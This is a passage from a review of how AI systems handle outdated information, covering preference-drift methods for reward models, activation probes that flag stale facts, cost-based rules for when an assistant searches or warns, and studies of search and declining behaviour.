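They tested PEARL on PRISM, a collection in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. After the initial training, they reversed all the ratings of half the users. The answers PEARL chose then had an average rating of 0.641 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that didn't restore uncertainty in this way got 0.616, the best sliding window got 0.560, and random choice got 0.542. A version that discounted all its certainty at the same rate scored about 0.06 below PEARL. Without drift, PEARL did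 about as well as a system that always chose the answer with the highest predicted rating.

The result supports targeted forgetting, but not quite for the case that motivated it. Reversing all of a user's ratings changes that person's preferences on length, accuracy and everything else at once. The experiment therefore shows that PEARL copes when some users change, but not that it can separate one person's changed preferences from the unchanged ones. It also does not directly test NS-DPO, because the methods differed mainly in how they reduced certainty. PEARL itself retrained its reward model on only the latest 2,000 ratings, which is a sliding window.

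Xie and colleagues built a test that does separate these cases. An invented user starts with likes and dislikes for film genres and later rates new films. The new ratings reverse the old preference for some genres and confirm it for others. The remaining genres don't come up again, so the old preferences for them still hold. A method that discounts every preference by age should do well on the reversed ones but risks losing those that haven't come up since.

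### Choosing a discount for real votes

These tests of NS-DPO and PEARL used only artificial drift, and no one seems to have tested the methods on real comparisons collected over several years. The available evidence suggests that no single discount would suit every kind of preference. In Xie and colleagues' data, the oldest research abstracts did not help to predict later ones, but the oldest Amazon reviews did, so giving those reviews a weight of 0.006 would waste most of their value.

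The votes on Chatbot Arena are another reason for caution, because NS-DPO learns only from choices between answers, and those votes showed no overall drift in 2024 for it to correct. If the aim is to match what users expect now, discounting by age makes more sense for judgments of whether an answer is acceptable, which Chen and colleagues found became stricter.

A developer who has dated comparisons can choose γ without knowing the drift budget. They can set aside the newest month, train a model on the earlier months with each of several values of γ, and keep the value whose model best predicts the newest month's comparisons. If a γ of 1 does best, the old comparisons are still useful at full weight. This method assumes that preferences will keep changing at about the same speed. The newest month may also differ for other reasons, as Meta's monthly batches apparently did, and the test would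 then favour a heavy discount even if nobody's preferences had changed.

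## Detecting outdated facts from a model's internal activations

The facts in a language model's weights have no dates, so a developer can't rely less on older ones as they can with dated comparisons. A system needs some other sign that an answer may be out of date. Two possible signs are low confidence and the pattern of the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while answering.

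### Why low confidence is a poor alarm

Entropy is a common measure of a model's uncertainty. It is low when one possible next word gets most of the probability and high when the model spreads the probability over many words. If the model gives two names probabilities of 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.33. If it gives ten names equal probability, the entropy is 2.30.

An outdated answer was once correct, so the training text contains plenty of support for it. A model whose training text ends in September 2022 has processed many pages that name Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania. When Josh Shapiro took over in January 2023, the model did not change, so asking it who the governor was produced the same answer with the same entropy.

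Elbadry and colleagues found that entropy averaged 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for answers that named a previous holder of the post, and 2.93 for names that did not appear in the post's history. Entropy is therefore of some use as a warning, but flagging answers above its 80th percentile missed 55% of the outdated answers, and 31% of them were more confident than the median correct answer.

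Some of this extra uncertainty arises because the fact is of a kind that can change, not because it has changed. Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024), in *MuLan*, found that Llama-2 gave the first token of its answer an average probability of 0.55 for facts that never change and 0.28 for facts that do. In the chat version, the gap was much smaller, 0.88 against 0.79. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, tested models with up to 72 billion parameters and found correlations of only 0.17 to 0.35 between a model's uncertainty and whether the answer to a question changes over time.

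### Outdated answers and invented ones

Elbadry and colleagues looked for a better signal in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes while the model processes text. They took the dated histories of 1,342 facts from Wikidata, a public database, about who headed a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation, or owned a company or other entity. They turned these histories into 3,511 questions, each about one year between 2010 and 2026, and kept only years in which a single holder was in place all year.

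The histories show whether a wrong answer is outdated or invented. Llama-2's answer to who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 was outdated: it gave Thomas Tuchel, a former coach, instead of Luis Enrique. Its answer for the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva was invented, because it gave Bilić, who appears nowhere in the club's recorded history, instead of Jelavić.

Tuchel left Paris before Llama-2's cutoff of September 2022, so that answer was already wrong when the training text ended. The model's answer that Wolf was governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 is stale in the strict sense, because he was still in office at the cutoff. For facts that had changed, the six models in the study named an earlier holder 850 times and gave a name that matched nobody in the history 2,139 times. Some of the unmatched names may be correct, because a history can omit holders or alternative spellings.

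A classifier trained only to separate outdated answers, such as Tuchel, from invented ones, such as Bilić, reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. The figure for Qwen-2.5 is uncertain because that model gave only 18 outdated answers. The result is plausible even if a model does not represent time, because its training text often mentions Tuchel with the Paris club, while an invented name may never appear with the club.

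### Training the probe

The main experiment used a probe to predict whether a fact had changed since the model's cutoff. The probe takes the activations of one layer at the first meaningful piece of the model's answer, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

probability of a change = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*)))

Here the *h*s are the activations, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* without changing the language model. Suppose there are three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 0.8, 0 and −0.4, and *b* is −0.3. The sum is 1.1, which gives a probability of 75%. A real layer has thousands of activations, and a penalty during training pushes many of the weights to zero.

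The researchers trained each probe on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest, keeping all questions about one fact in the same group. Otherwise, a probe could have learned the label for Pennsylvania's governor from a question about 2024 and repeated it for 2025.

The probes could also use the year in the question to predict whether a fact was outdated. For a model with a 2022 cutoff, a question about 2025 can concern a change after the cutoff, but one about 2015 can't. The researchers therefore trained and tested the probes again using only questions about years after each model's cutoff year. This lowered the AUROC, which had been 0.94 to 0.98 with all years included, by 0.09 on average.

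| Model | Cutoff | All years | Years after the cutoff | New kind of fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | September 2022 | 0.975 | 0.914 | 0.845 |
| Mistral-7B | September 2023 | 0.973 | 0.925 | 0.834 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | December 2023 | 0.959 | 0.923 | 0.856 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.827 | 0.782 |
| Gemma-2-9B | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.801 | 0.875 |
| Gemma-2-2B | June 2024 | 0.942 | 0.828 | 0.731 |

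For the last column, the researchers extended the data to 18 kinds of fact, including honours and corporate structure. They trained the probe on 17 kinds and tested it on the one left out, so it could not rely on what it had learned about a particular kind, such as football coaches.

Even after the restriction, the year in a question gives a clue to its label. The paper's definition of a changed fact doesn't depend on that year, but the labelling procedure in its appendix marks a question as changed if the correct officeholder for that question took office after the cutoff. A question about 2026 is therefore more likely to be labelled as changed than one about 2024. The clue explains only part of the result, because the average AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.881 when the researchers removed dates and other time expressions from the prompts.

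### How other detectors compare

Methods that measure confidence or truthfulness had average scores between 0.49 and 0.56, about as good as guessing. They included entropy, semantic entropy (which measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question repeatedly) and probes that other researchers designed to detect false statements.

However, these methods are designed to detect wrong answers, and the models were usually wrong about unchanged facts too. Depending on the model, only 8–24% of their answers about unchanged facts were correct, counting questions from all years. If the same holds for the later years, even a perfect detector of wrong answers would give nearly every question the same score, and its AUROC for finding changed facts would be only 0.54 to 0.62. The comparison shows that looking for errors is a poor way to find changed facts in these data, but not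 how well the methods would work on a model that knows most of the unchanged facts.

The finding that the drift signal is separate from correctness and uncertainty calls for the same caution. Elbadry and colleagues removed from the activations the directions that best predicted correctness and uncertainty, then retrained the probe. Its AUROC changed by at most 0.002, so the probe does not only measure confidence. But changed facts and wrong answers were only loosely related in these data, so there was little reason to expect a probe for one to resemble a probe for the other.

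The constant-rate formula, which uses only past changes and elapsed time, is a stronger baseline. On the 92% of questions about facts that had changed at least once before, it reached an AUROC of 0.709, against 0.905 for the probe. The probe also scored higher within each group, with 0.920 on coaches against the formula's 0.810 and 0.808 on owners against 0.652, so its lead does not come simply from telling coaches from owners. On the remaining 8% of questions, where the formula does no better than chance, the probe reached 0.777.

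### Choosing what to check

To see whether the probe would help in practice, the researchers simulated a system that can check only some of its answers. Each method ranked the test questions, and the system looked up the top 20% in a database. The lookup always returned the right answer, so the simulation tested only how well each method chooses questions.

| Method of choosing | Outdated facts found with 20% of questions checked |
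|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% |
| Semantic entropy | 24% |
| Probe for correctness | 29% |
| Entropy of the answer's first piece | 45% |
| Constant-rate formula | 49% |
| Drift probe | 63% |

If 100 of 1,000 facts were outdated, 200 checks would find 63 of them with the drift probe and 49 with the formula. The drift probe's other 137 checks would go to facts that had not changed. The correctness probe had the same design and used the same activations, so the drift probe's advantage over it comes from its training labels.

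The gain in overall accuracy was smaller. When 20% of questions were checked, 76.5% of the final answers were correct if the drift probe selected the questions, compared with 73.0% for first-piece entropy and 71.7% for random selection. Matching the probe's accuracy with entropy required checking 29% of the questions. Among facts with no recorded change before the cutoff, the probe found 48% of the outdated ones and entropy found 44%, so the probe adds little for facts without a history of change.

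The figures for random choice imply that about 65% of the answers were right before any checks, which is hard to reconcile with how rarely the models were right in the full dataset. First-piece entropy also did far better here than its near-chance AUROC would suggest. The simulation may therefore have used a different set of questions or scored them differently, and its results are more useful for ranking the methods than for predicting how many errors a real system would catch.

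### What the probe could be reading

A model can't contain information about an event after its training text ended. If two clubs have equally successful coaches and one coach resigns unexpectedly a year after the cutoff, nothing in the model can indicate which one. The probe must be using information from before the cutoff about how likely a later change is.

Such information can produce a high AUROC without any knowledge of later events. Suppose half of all facts have a 5% chance of changing and the other half have an 80% chance. A detector that scores each fact only by which half it belongs to has an AUROC of 0.88, about the same as the average probe.

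A model's activations contain information about whether a fact can change. Fierro and colleagues trained linear probes to detect this and tested them on kinds of fact the probes had not encountered. The probes' accuracy was 0.74 to 0.89, compared with 0.60 to 0.64 for a classifier that used only the wording of the question templates. The wording of real questions can be more informative. Pletenev and colleagues trained a small classifier on users' questions, and it separated changing from lasting answers with an F1 score of 0.906, where guessing would give 0.637. The drift probe has a harder task because it has to rank facts about posts and ownership against each other, and all of them can change.

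Training text also contains information that the constant-rate formula ignores, such as how long someone has been in office, when a term ends and who has announced a retirement. Pennsylvania's term limit barred Wolf from standing again in 2022, so text from before September 2022 was enough to predict that the state would soon have a new governor. The probe also worked better for facts with more coverage. Elbadry and colleagues counted how often a fact's holders appeared near a date or a word such as "former" in a large public text collection. The AUROC was 0.782 for the quarter of facts with the fewest such mentions and 0.945 for the quarter with the most. This is consistent with the probe relying on what the model has learned about a post's history, although the collection is only a substitute for the models' training text.

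Some models may also have learned about changes after their supposed cutoff, because stated dates are unreliable and Pęzik and colleagues found that many models have several partial cutoffs. Elbadry and colleagues tested how much the exact date matters by discarding training facts whose label would differ if the cutoff were up to a year earlier or later. On the 18 kinds of fact, the AUROC fell only from 0.882 to 0.840. But the test facts kept their original labels, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a model had learned about some later changes.

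Hossain and colleagues built a dataset entirely from facts that had changed, so a probe could rely less on how prone a fact is to change. They trained the probe to find facts for which a model preferred the old name although it could produce the new one. On people and organisations that were not in the training data, the AUROC was 0.47 to 0.66, and at the researchers' chosen threshold the probe found 3–23% of the cases. This is a reason to doubt that a simple probe can recognise every kind of outdated answer. It is not a failed replication, because the models had no post-training and the probe had to predict which name a model preferred, not whether a fact had changed.

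If the drift probe mainly estimates how likely a fact was to have changed, it will miss unexpected changes. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) describes this weakness in an earlier system, which predicts how long a fact usually lasts and lowers the model's confidence as that time runs out. When a fact that normally lasts ten years changes after one, the system can leave the model confident in the old answer.

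A fairer baseline than the constant-rate formula would be a classifier trained on the same labels as the probe and given the question, the cutoff date and the fact's full history up to that date. If it performed as well as the probe, the activations would be a convenient source of information that is also available elsewhere.

### Comparing probes from different models

Elbadry and colleagues argue that the probe detects something specific to each model's knowledge. They chose facts that changed between the cutoffs of two models, so that each fact was outdated for the earlier model and current for the later one, and asked both models the same questions. In seven pairs of models that did not include Llama-2, the earlier model's probe gave the higher score with a probability of 0.975 to 0.995.

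Using identical questions rules out differences in wording, but each model had its own probe, trained on different labels. Suppose both models represent only the type of job and the year in the question. A probe trained with a 2022 cutoff would learn that most questions about coaches in 2025 involve a change since the cutoff, while a probe trained with a 2024 cutoff would learn that fewer do. The first probe would then give the same question a higher score, even if the two models had identical activations.

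The choice of facts makes this problem worse, because every question in the comparison is labeled "changed" for one probe and "unchanged" for the other. Any two probes that fit their labels well would pass the test. The comparison of Llama-2 with Qwen-2.5 used 985 questions, but a fifth of Llama-2's 1,994 questions from after its cutoff year would be only about 400, so some of the questions may also have been in the training data. The high scores show that each probe had learned its own model's labels, but they don't show where the information came from.

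A better control would be to train two classifiers on the question text alone, one with each model's labels. If these classifiers differed as much as the probes did, comparing the probes would give no evidence of model-specific knowledge. If they differed much less, that would be good evidence that the activations add something.

Another open question is whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. Elbadry and colleagues removed a direction that separates outdated from correct answers. This changed at most 9% of a model's answers, and none of the 300 from Llama-2. But the direction they removed was almost unrelated to the one the probe uses, so the result doesn't show whether models use what the probe finds.

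### How far the results extend

The six models have 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs from 2022 to 2024, and they got most of the questions wrong. A larger model that knows more about each post might have a stronger signal or make different mistakes. Even the extended data mostly concern people and organisations, and include nothing on medical guidelines, statutes or software, where changes follow other patterns.

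No one seems to have published a replication of the drift probe or a test on a much larger model. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) covers larger models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but it uses their answers, not their activations, to compare what they know about 2,226 facts with what they claim to know. Outsiders can't run the probe on a closed model such as GPT-5 because they have no access to its activations.

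A developer who does have access will have few changed facts to train the probe on if the model comes out only four months after its cutoff. The developer can't simply reuse a probe trained on an older model, because the new model's activations have different meanings. The labels also go out of date. The study's histories end in April 2026, so a probe trained on them has no examples of later changes.

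## When a system should check a fact or warn the user

A system may estimate how likely a fact is to be out of date from its change rate or with a drift probe, but it still has to decide what to do about it. Searching takes time and money, and often only confirms the answer. The simplest rule is to check when

probability of staleness × cost of a wrong answer > cost of checking

### A coach, a dose and a battle

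Suppose a search costs 1 cent and, a year after a model's cutoff, someone asks it three questions. The change rates and costs in the table are illustrative.

| Question | Changes per year | Probability of staleness | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected loss | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who coaches this football club? | 0.5 | 39% | 20 cents | 7.9 cents | Yes |
| What is the right dose of this drug? | 0.02 | 2% | $1,000 | $19.80 | Yes |
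| When was the Battle of Waterloo? | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 20 cents | 0.002 cents | No |

The assistant should check who the coach is because coaches change often, and check the dose because a mistake could injure someone. A search is worthwhile when the probability of a wrong answer exceeds the burden of checking divided by the harm the error would do. That threshold is 5% for the coach and 0.001% for the dose. The harm also depends on the user's purpose. Naming the wrong coach matters little in a pub quiz but more in a printed match programme, and the assistant often has to guess which one the answer is for.

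The rule assumes that a search always finds the right answer. In practice, it can miss the new answer or turn up an old page that overturns a correct one. A fuller version is

benefit of checking = (*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *h*) × cost of a wrong answer

where *p* is the probability of staleness, *r* is the chance that a search corrects an outdated answer, and *h* is the chance that it spoils a correct one. If *r* is 90% and *h* is 2%, searching for the coach is still worth 6.8 cents. Searching for the date of Waterloo loses 0.4 cents, even before the cost of the search.

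Both versions account only for answers that have gone out of date. A model can also give the wrong dose when the correct one has never changed, so for high-stakes questions *p* should be the probability that the answer is wrong for any reason.

### When no check is possible

If the user has turned search off or has no connection, the assistant can still give a warning, but this helps only people who act on it. Suppose one user in five looks up the answer after a warning, and we value the attention needed to read the warning at half a cent. The warning is worth including in the coach example, where it saves a fifth of 7.9 cents, or about 1.6 cents, but not in the Waterloo example, where it saves almost nothing.

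For the dose, the warning saves about $4 but leaves an expected loss of about $16. If the trouble of reading the package label is equivalent to a $1 loss for the user, the assistant should refer them to the label and not state a dose.

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the system prompt for one of its chat models, has a rule like this for children's over-the-counter medicines. If search is available, the model should find the product's label and compare it with an official copy. If it can't find the label, it should refer the parent to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor rather than give a dose from memory. Anthropic explains that the dose depends on the child's weight and the product, and that a small error can harm an infant. These reasons would justify the rule even if doses never changed.

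### What developers tell their assistants

The same prompt, dated 9 November 2026, gives the model a reliable cutoff of the end of May 2026, so the model does not have to guess it. When someone asks about a current office-holder, the model should give its latest information from before the cutoff, say that this may be outdated, and suggest a web search. Andy Burnham became British prime minister in July, after the cutoff, so without search the model should name Keir Starmer and add the warning. If a user mentions that Burnham is prime minister, the model should neither confirm nor deny it. It should mention its cutoff only when relevant.

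Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) says the model should point out any name, figure or web address it can't verify. If it has no real basis for one, it should admit that it doesn't know. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, tells the model to use an available tool, such as search, before asking the user to look something up.

Developers sometimes write recent news into the prompt. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic explains that US export controls led it to suspend two models in June 2026 and that it restored them on 1 July. It also warns that things may have changed since it wrote the notice. Simon Willison, a programmer, describes an earlier case on his weblog. Anthropic had to state in the Claude 4.6 prompt that Donald Trump was president. Without that line, the model would deny that he was, because of its cutoff and because it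 had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the line for version 4.7, which had a later cutoff.

Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the published prompts apply to some chats with search turned off, and that the versions for chats with search on are not published. Outsiders therefore can't read the instructions that matter most for deciding when to search.

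OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, lists wrong medication doses among the mistakes a model may make. It recommends expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes*. But in March it had updated GPT-5.3 Instant to give fewer unnecessary caveats. Anthropic also asks for brief caveats, so both companies want warnings only where they are useful.

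### Whether models search when they should

Older benchmarks such as FreshQA and RealTime QA scored answers to questions about changing facts or recent news. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, also scored the decision to search. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' cutoffs, and 200 about widely known facts. Every question had a "not enough information" option.

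GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90–92% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on 39 of the news questions (20%) and got 38 of them right. On 90 of the 152 news questions where it did not search, it chose "not enough information", although its search tool could probably have found the answer.

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched 98–99% of the time when a news question contained a year or a word such as "recent", and 77–82% of the time otherwise. Without such a cue, Mistral Small's rate fell from 34% to 2%. This is a weakness in ordinary use, because people who ask who coaches a club rarely add "currently".

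The study is preliminary. The researchers ran each question once, and no person checked the questions, some of which had wrong answer keys. They instructed every model except GPT-5 mini to avoid unnecessary searches. The search records for two other models were unusable. Most of the models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,000 real requests that users had donated. The table shows how often each model searched. For the requests on which a model searched, the table also gives the average factuality of its answers with search off and with search on. A language model scored factuality out of 5.

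| Model | Requests with a search | Factuality, search off | Factuality, search on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 14% | 2.81 | 3.50 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 58% | 2.50 | 3.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 77% | 3.30 | 3.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83% | 3.41 | 3.29 |

Search helped three of the four models. It made Claude's answers more complete but slightly less factual, so some of its searches were probably unnecessary or harmful. All four models scored higher on requests they chose not to search for, which suggests they can often recognise what they can answer unaided. Many of the requests may not have concerned changing facts, so GPT's 14% does not show that it searched too little.

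Instructions explain only part of the difference in how often models search. When Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, o4-mini's searches fell from 634 to 478, but GPT-5.3-chat made 140 with the same instructions. A developer who wants a model to search more selectively may therefore have to change its training as well as its prompt.

### Declining and handling false claims

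Without search, the five models that Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested declined to answer 43–77% of the news questions and almost none of the others. When they answered a news question, they were right 69–79% of the time, far above the 25% expected from guessing, which means many of the questions contained clues to the answer. They gave wrong answers to only about 5–18% of all the news questions.

Refusal rates depend heavily on the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 59% of the multiple-choice news questions, but Pęzik and colleagues found that it declined 99% of the open questions in LLMLagBench about events after its measured cutoff. The open questions had no answer options, and the instructions asked models to admit when they didn't know. The small model Gemma 3 4B declined only 13% of the open questions.

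Search can also make a model less likely to decline unanswerable questions. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), search raised accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0% but lowered accuracy at declining unanswerable ones by 12.8%. The harm was greatest for questions that left out necessary context, because the models looked for evidence when they should have asked what the user meant.

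There is less evidence on false claims about recent events. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports that models were much less accurate when they fact-checked claims from after their cutoff, but it tested older models. In the tests of assistants' memory, even Gemini 3.1 Pro usually accepted outdated facts about the user when a question assumed them. Models can also make the opposite mistake, as when Gemini 3 rejected the true date. Anthropic's rule of neither confirming nor denying such claims should prevent both errors, though it leaves the user without an answer until someone searches.

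### Silent errors and ignored warnings

Users can't tell which answers to check if a model never warns that an answer may be outdated, or if it adds the same disclaimer to everything. For questions whose answers change over time, *AbstentionBench* (2025) accepts either a refusal or an approximate answer with a note about the model's knowledge cutoff. A model could meet that standard by adding the note to every answer, so a good test also has to penalise notes on stable facts.

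Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are outdated. A blanket warning covers all 50, but only one warning in 20 is justified. A selective system warns about the 100 riskiest answers, including 35 of the outdated ones, so about one warning in three is justified. If users heed 5% of the blanket warnings and half of the selective ones, the blanket warning prevents 2.5 errors on average and the selective system prevents 17.5. If users paid equal attention to both, the blanket warning would prevent more errors.

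So far, we have learned little from experiments about how much attention users pay to warnings. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short advice texts with a disclaimer in one of three places or with no disclaimer. Average trust was 3.94 out of 5, and placement had no significant effect on how much people felt the disclaimer influenced them. Some took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. However, people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when the text had no disclaimer, so the measure is unreliable. The study also didn't test whether people checked anything.

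*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, including one with medical students that compared the standard warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" with no warning. According to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026), the review found such labels may be a weak safeguard.

Seeing an answer may also make users less cautious. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had a financial incentive to be accurate. An outdated answer can therefore mislead someone who would otherwise have admitted not knowing.

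Some warnings are also disappearing. Only 1% of chatbots' answers to health questions in 2025 carried a medical disclaimer, according to a study described in EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings*. The study did not count advice to see a doctor, which may be more useful than a statement that the chatbot is not a doctor.

None of these experiments tested a warning about the date of an answer, and no one seems to have published one that did. The closest examples are notices about the age of news articles. In June 2020, Facebook began to notify people who were about to share an article more than 90 days old, though they could still share it, according to Facebook's *Providing People With Additional Context About Content They Share* (2020). The Guardian puts a yellow label with the publication date on older articles, according to Consumer Reports, which cites early pandemic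 advice against wearing masks as an example of why dates matter. Health authorities soon reversed that advice, so it was dangerous to share well before it was 90 days old, while many older articles are still accurate.

### What a useful flag contains

A useful flag should let the user apply the decision rule themselves. They know what a mistake would cost them, so the assistant needs to supply the date of the information, how quickly such facts change and what would confirm the answer. For the British prime minister, a model with a cutoff of May 2026 could write:

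*As of May 2026, the prime minister was Keir Starmer. The post had changed hands five times in the previous ten years. The government's website has the current name.*

When an answer comes from a retrieved document, the assistant can give the document's date and, if the store records one, its period of validity. When an answer comes from the model's weights, the assistant should make clear that any date it gives is the model's cutoff, because the information may be years older.

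Naming a source makes a fact easier to check, whereas a general reminder to verify important information leaves the user to work out where to look. There is also some evidence that sources help. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources.

A flag can go out of date too. *Verified, not generated* (2026) studied university students who used AI-written study materials that a tutor had checked. The students trusted the "verified" label because they knew the tutor. But the label could stay in place after the checks had become superficial or a new model had changed the materials. The paper recommends recording who checked what, and when. Similarly, an assistant that has just searched could give the source and the date of the search.

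### A flag for a reward model

Users don't see a reward model's scores, so the flag has to go to the developer or the program that trains the policy. It can contain the same three kinds of information. The date is when people made the comparisons, plus the version of the policy that wrote the answers. The change rate is how much accuracy earlier reward models lost on later batches of comparisons. The confirmation is a small set of new comparisons.

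Suppose a reward model agreed with people on 72% of pairs when it was new. On 200 new pairs, random variation typically moves this figure by about 3 percentage points, so a fall to 62% would be clear evidence of a problem. At $2 per comparison, the check costs $400. If training on a bad reward model would waste $50,000, the check is worthwhile whenever the probability that the model is bad exceeds 0.8%. Given how poorly Meta's reward models did on new monthly batches, the actual probability is likely much higher.

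The training program can act on the result automatically, for example by pausing when accuracy falls below a set level. If the 200 pairs include some old ones, the developer can also tell whether a change in people's preferences or something else caused the drop.
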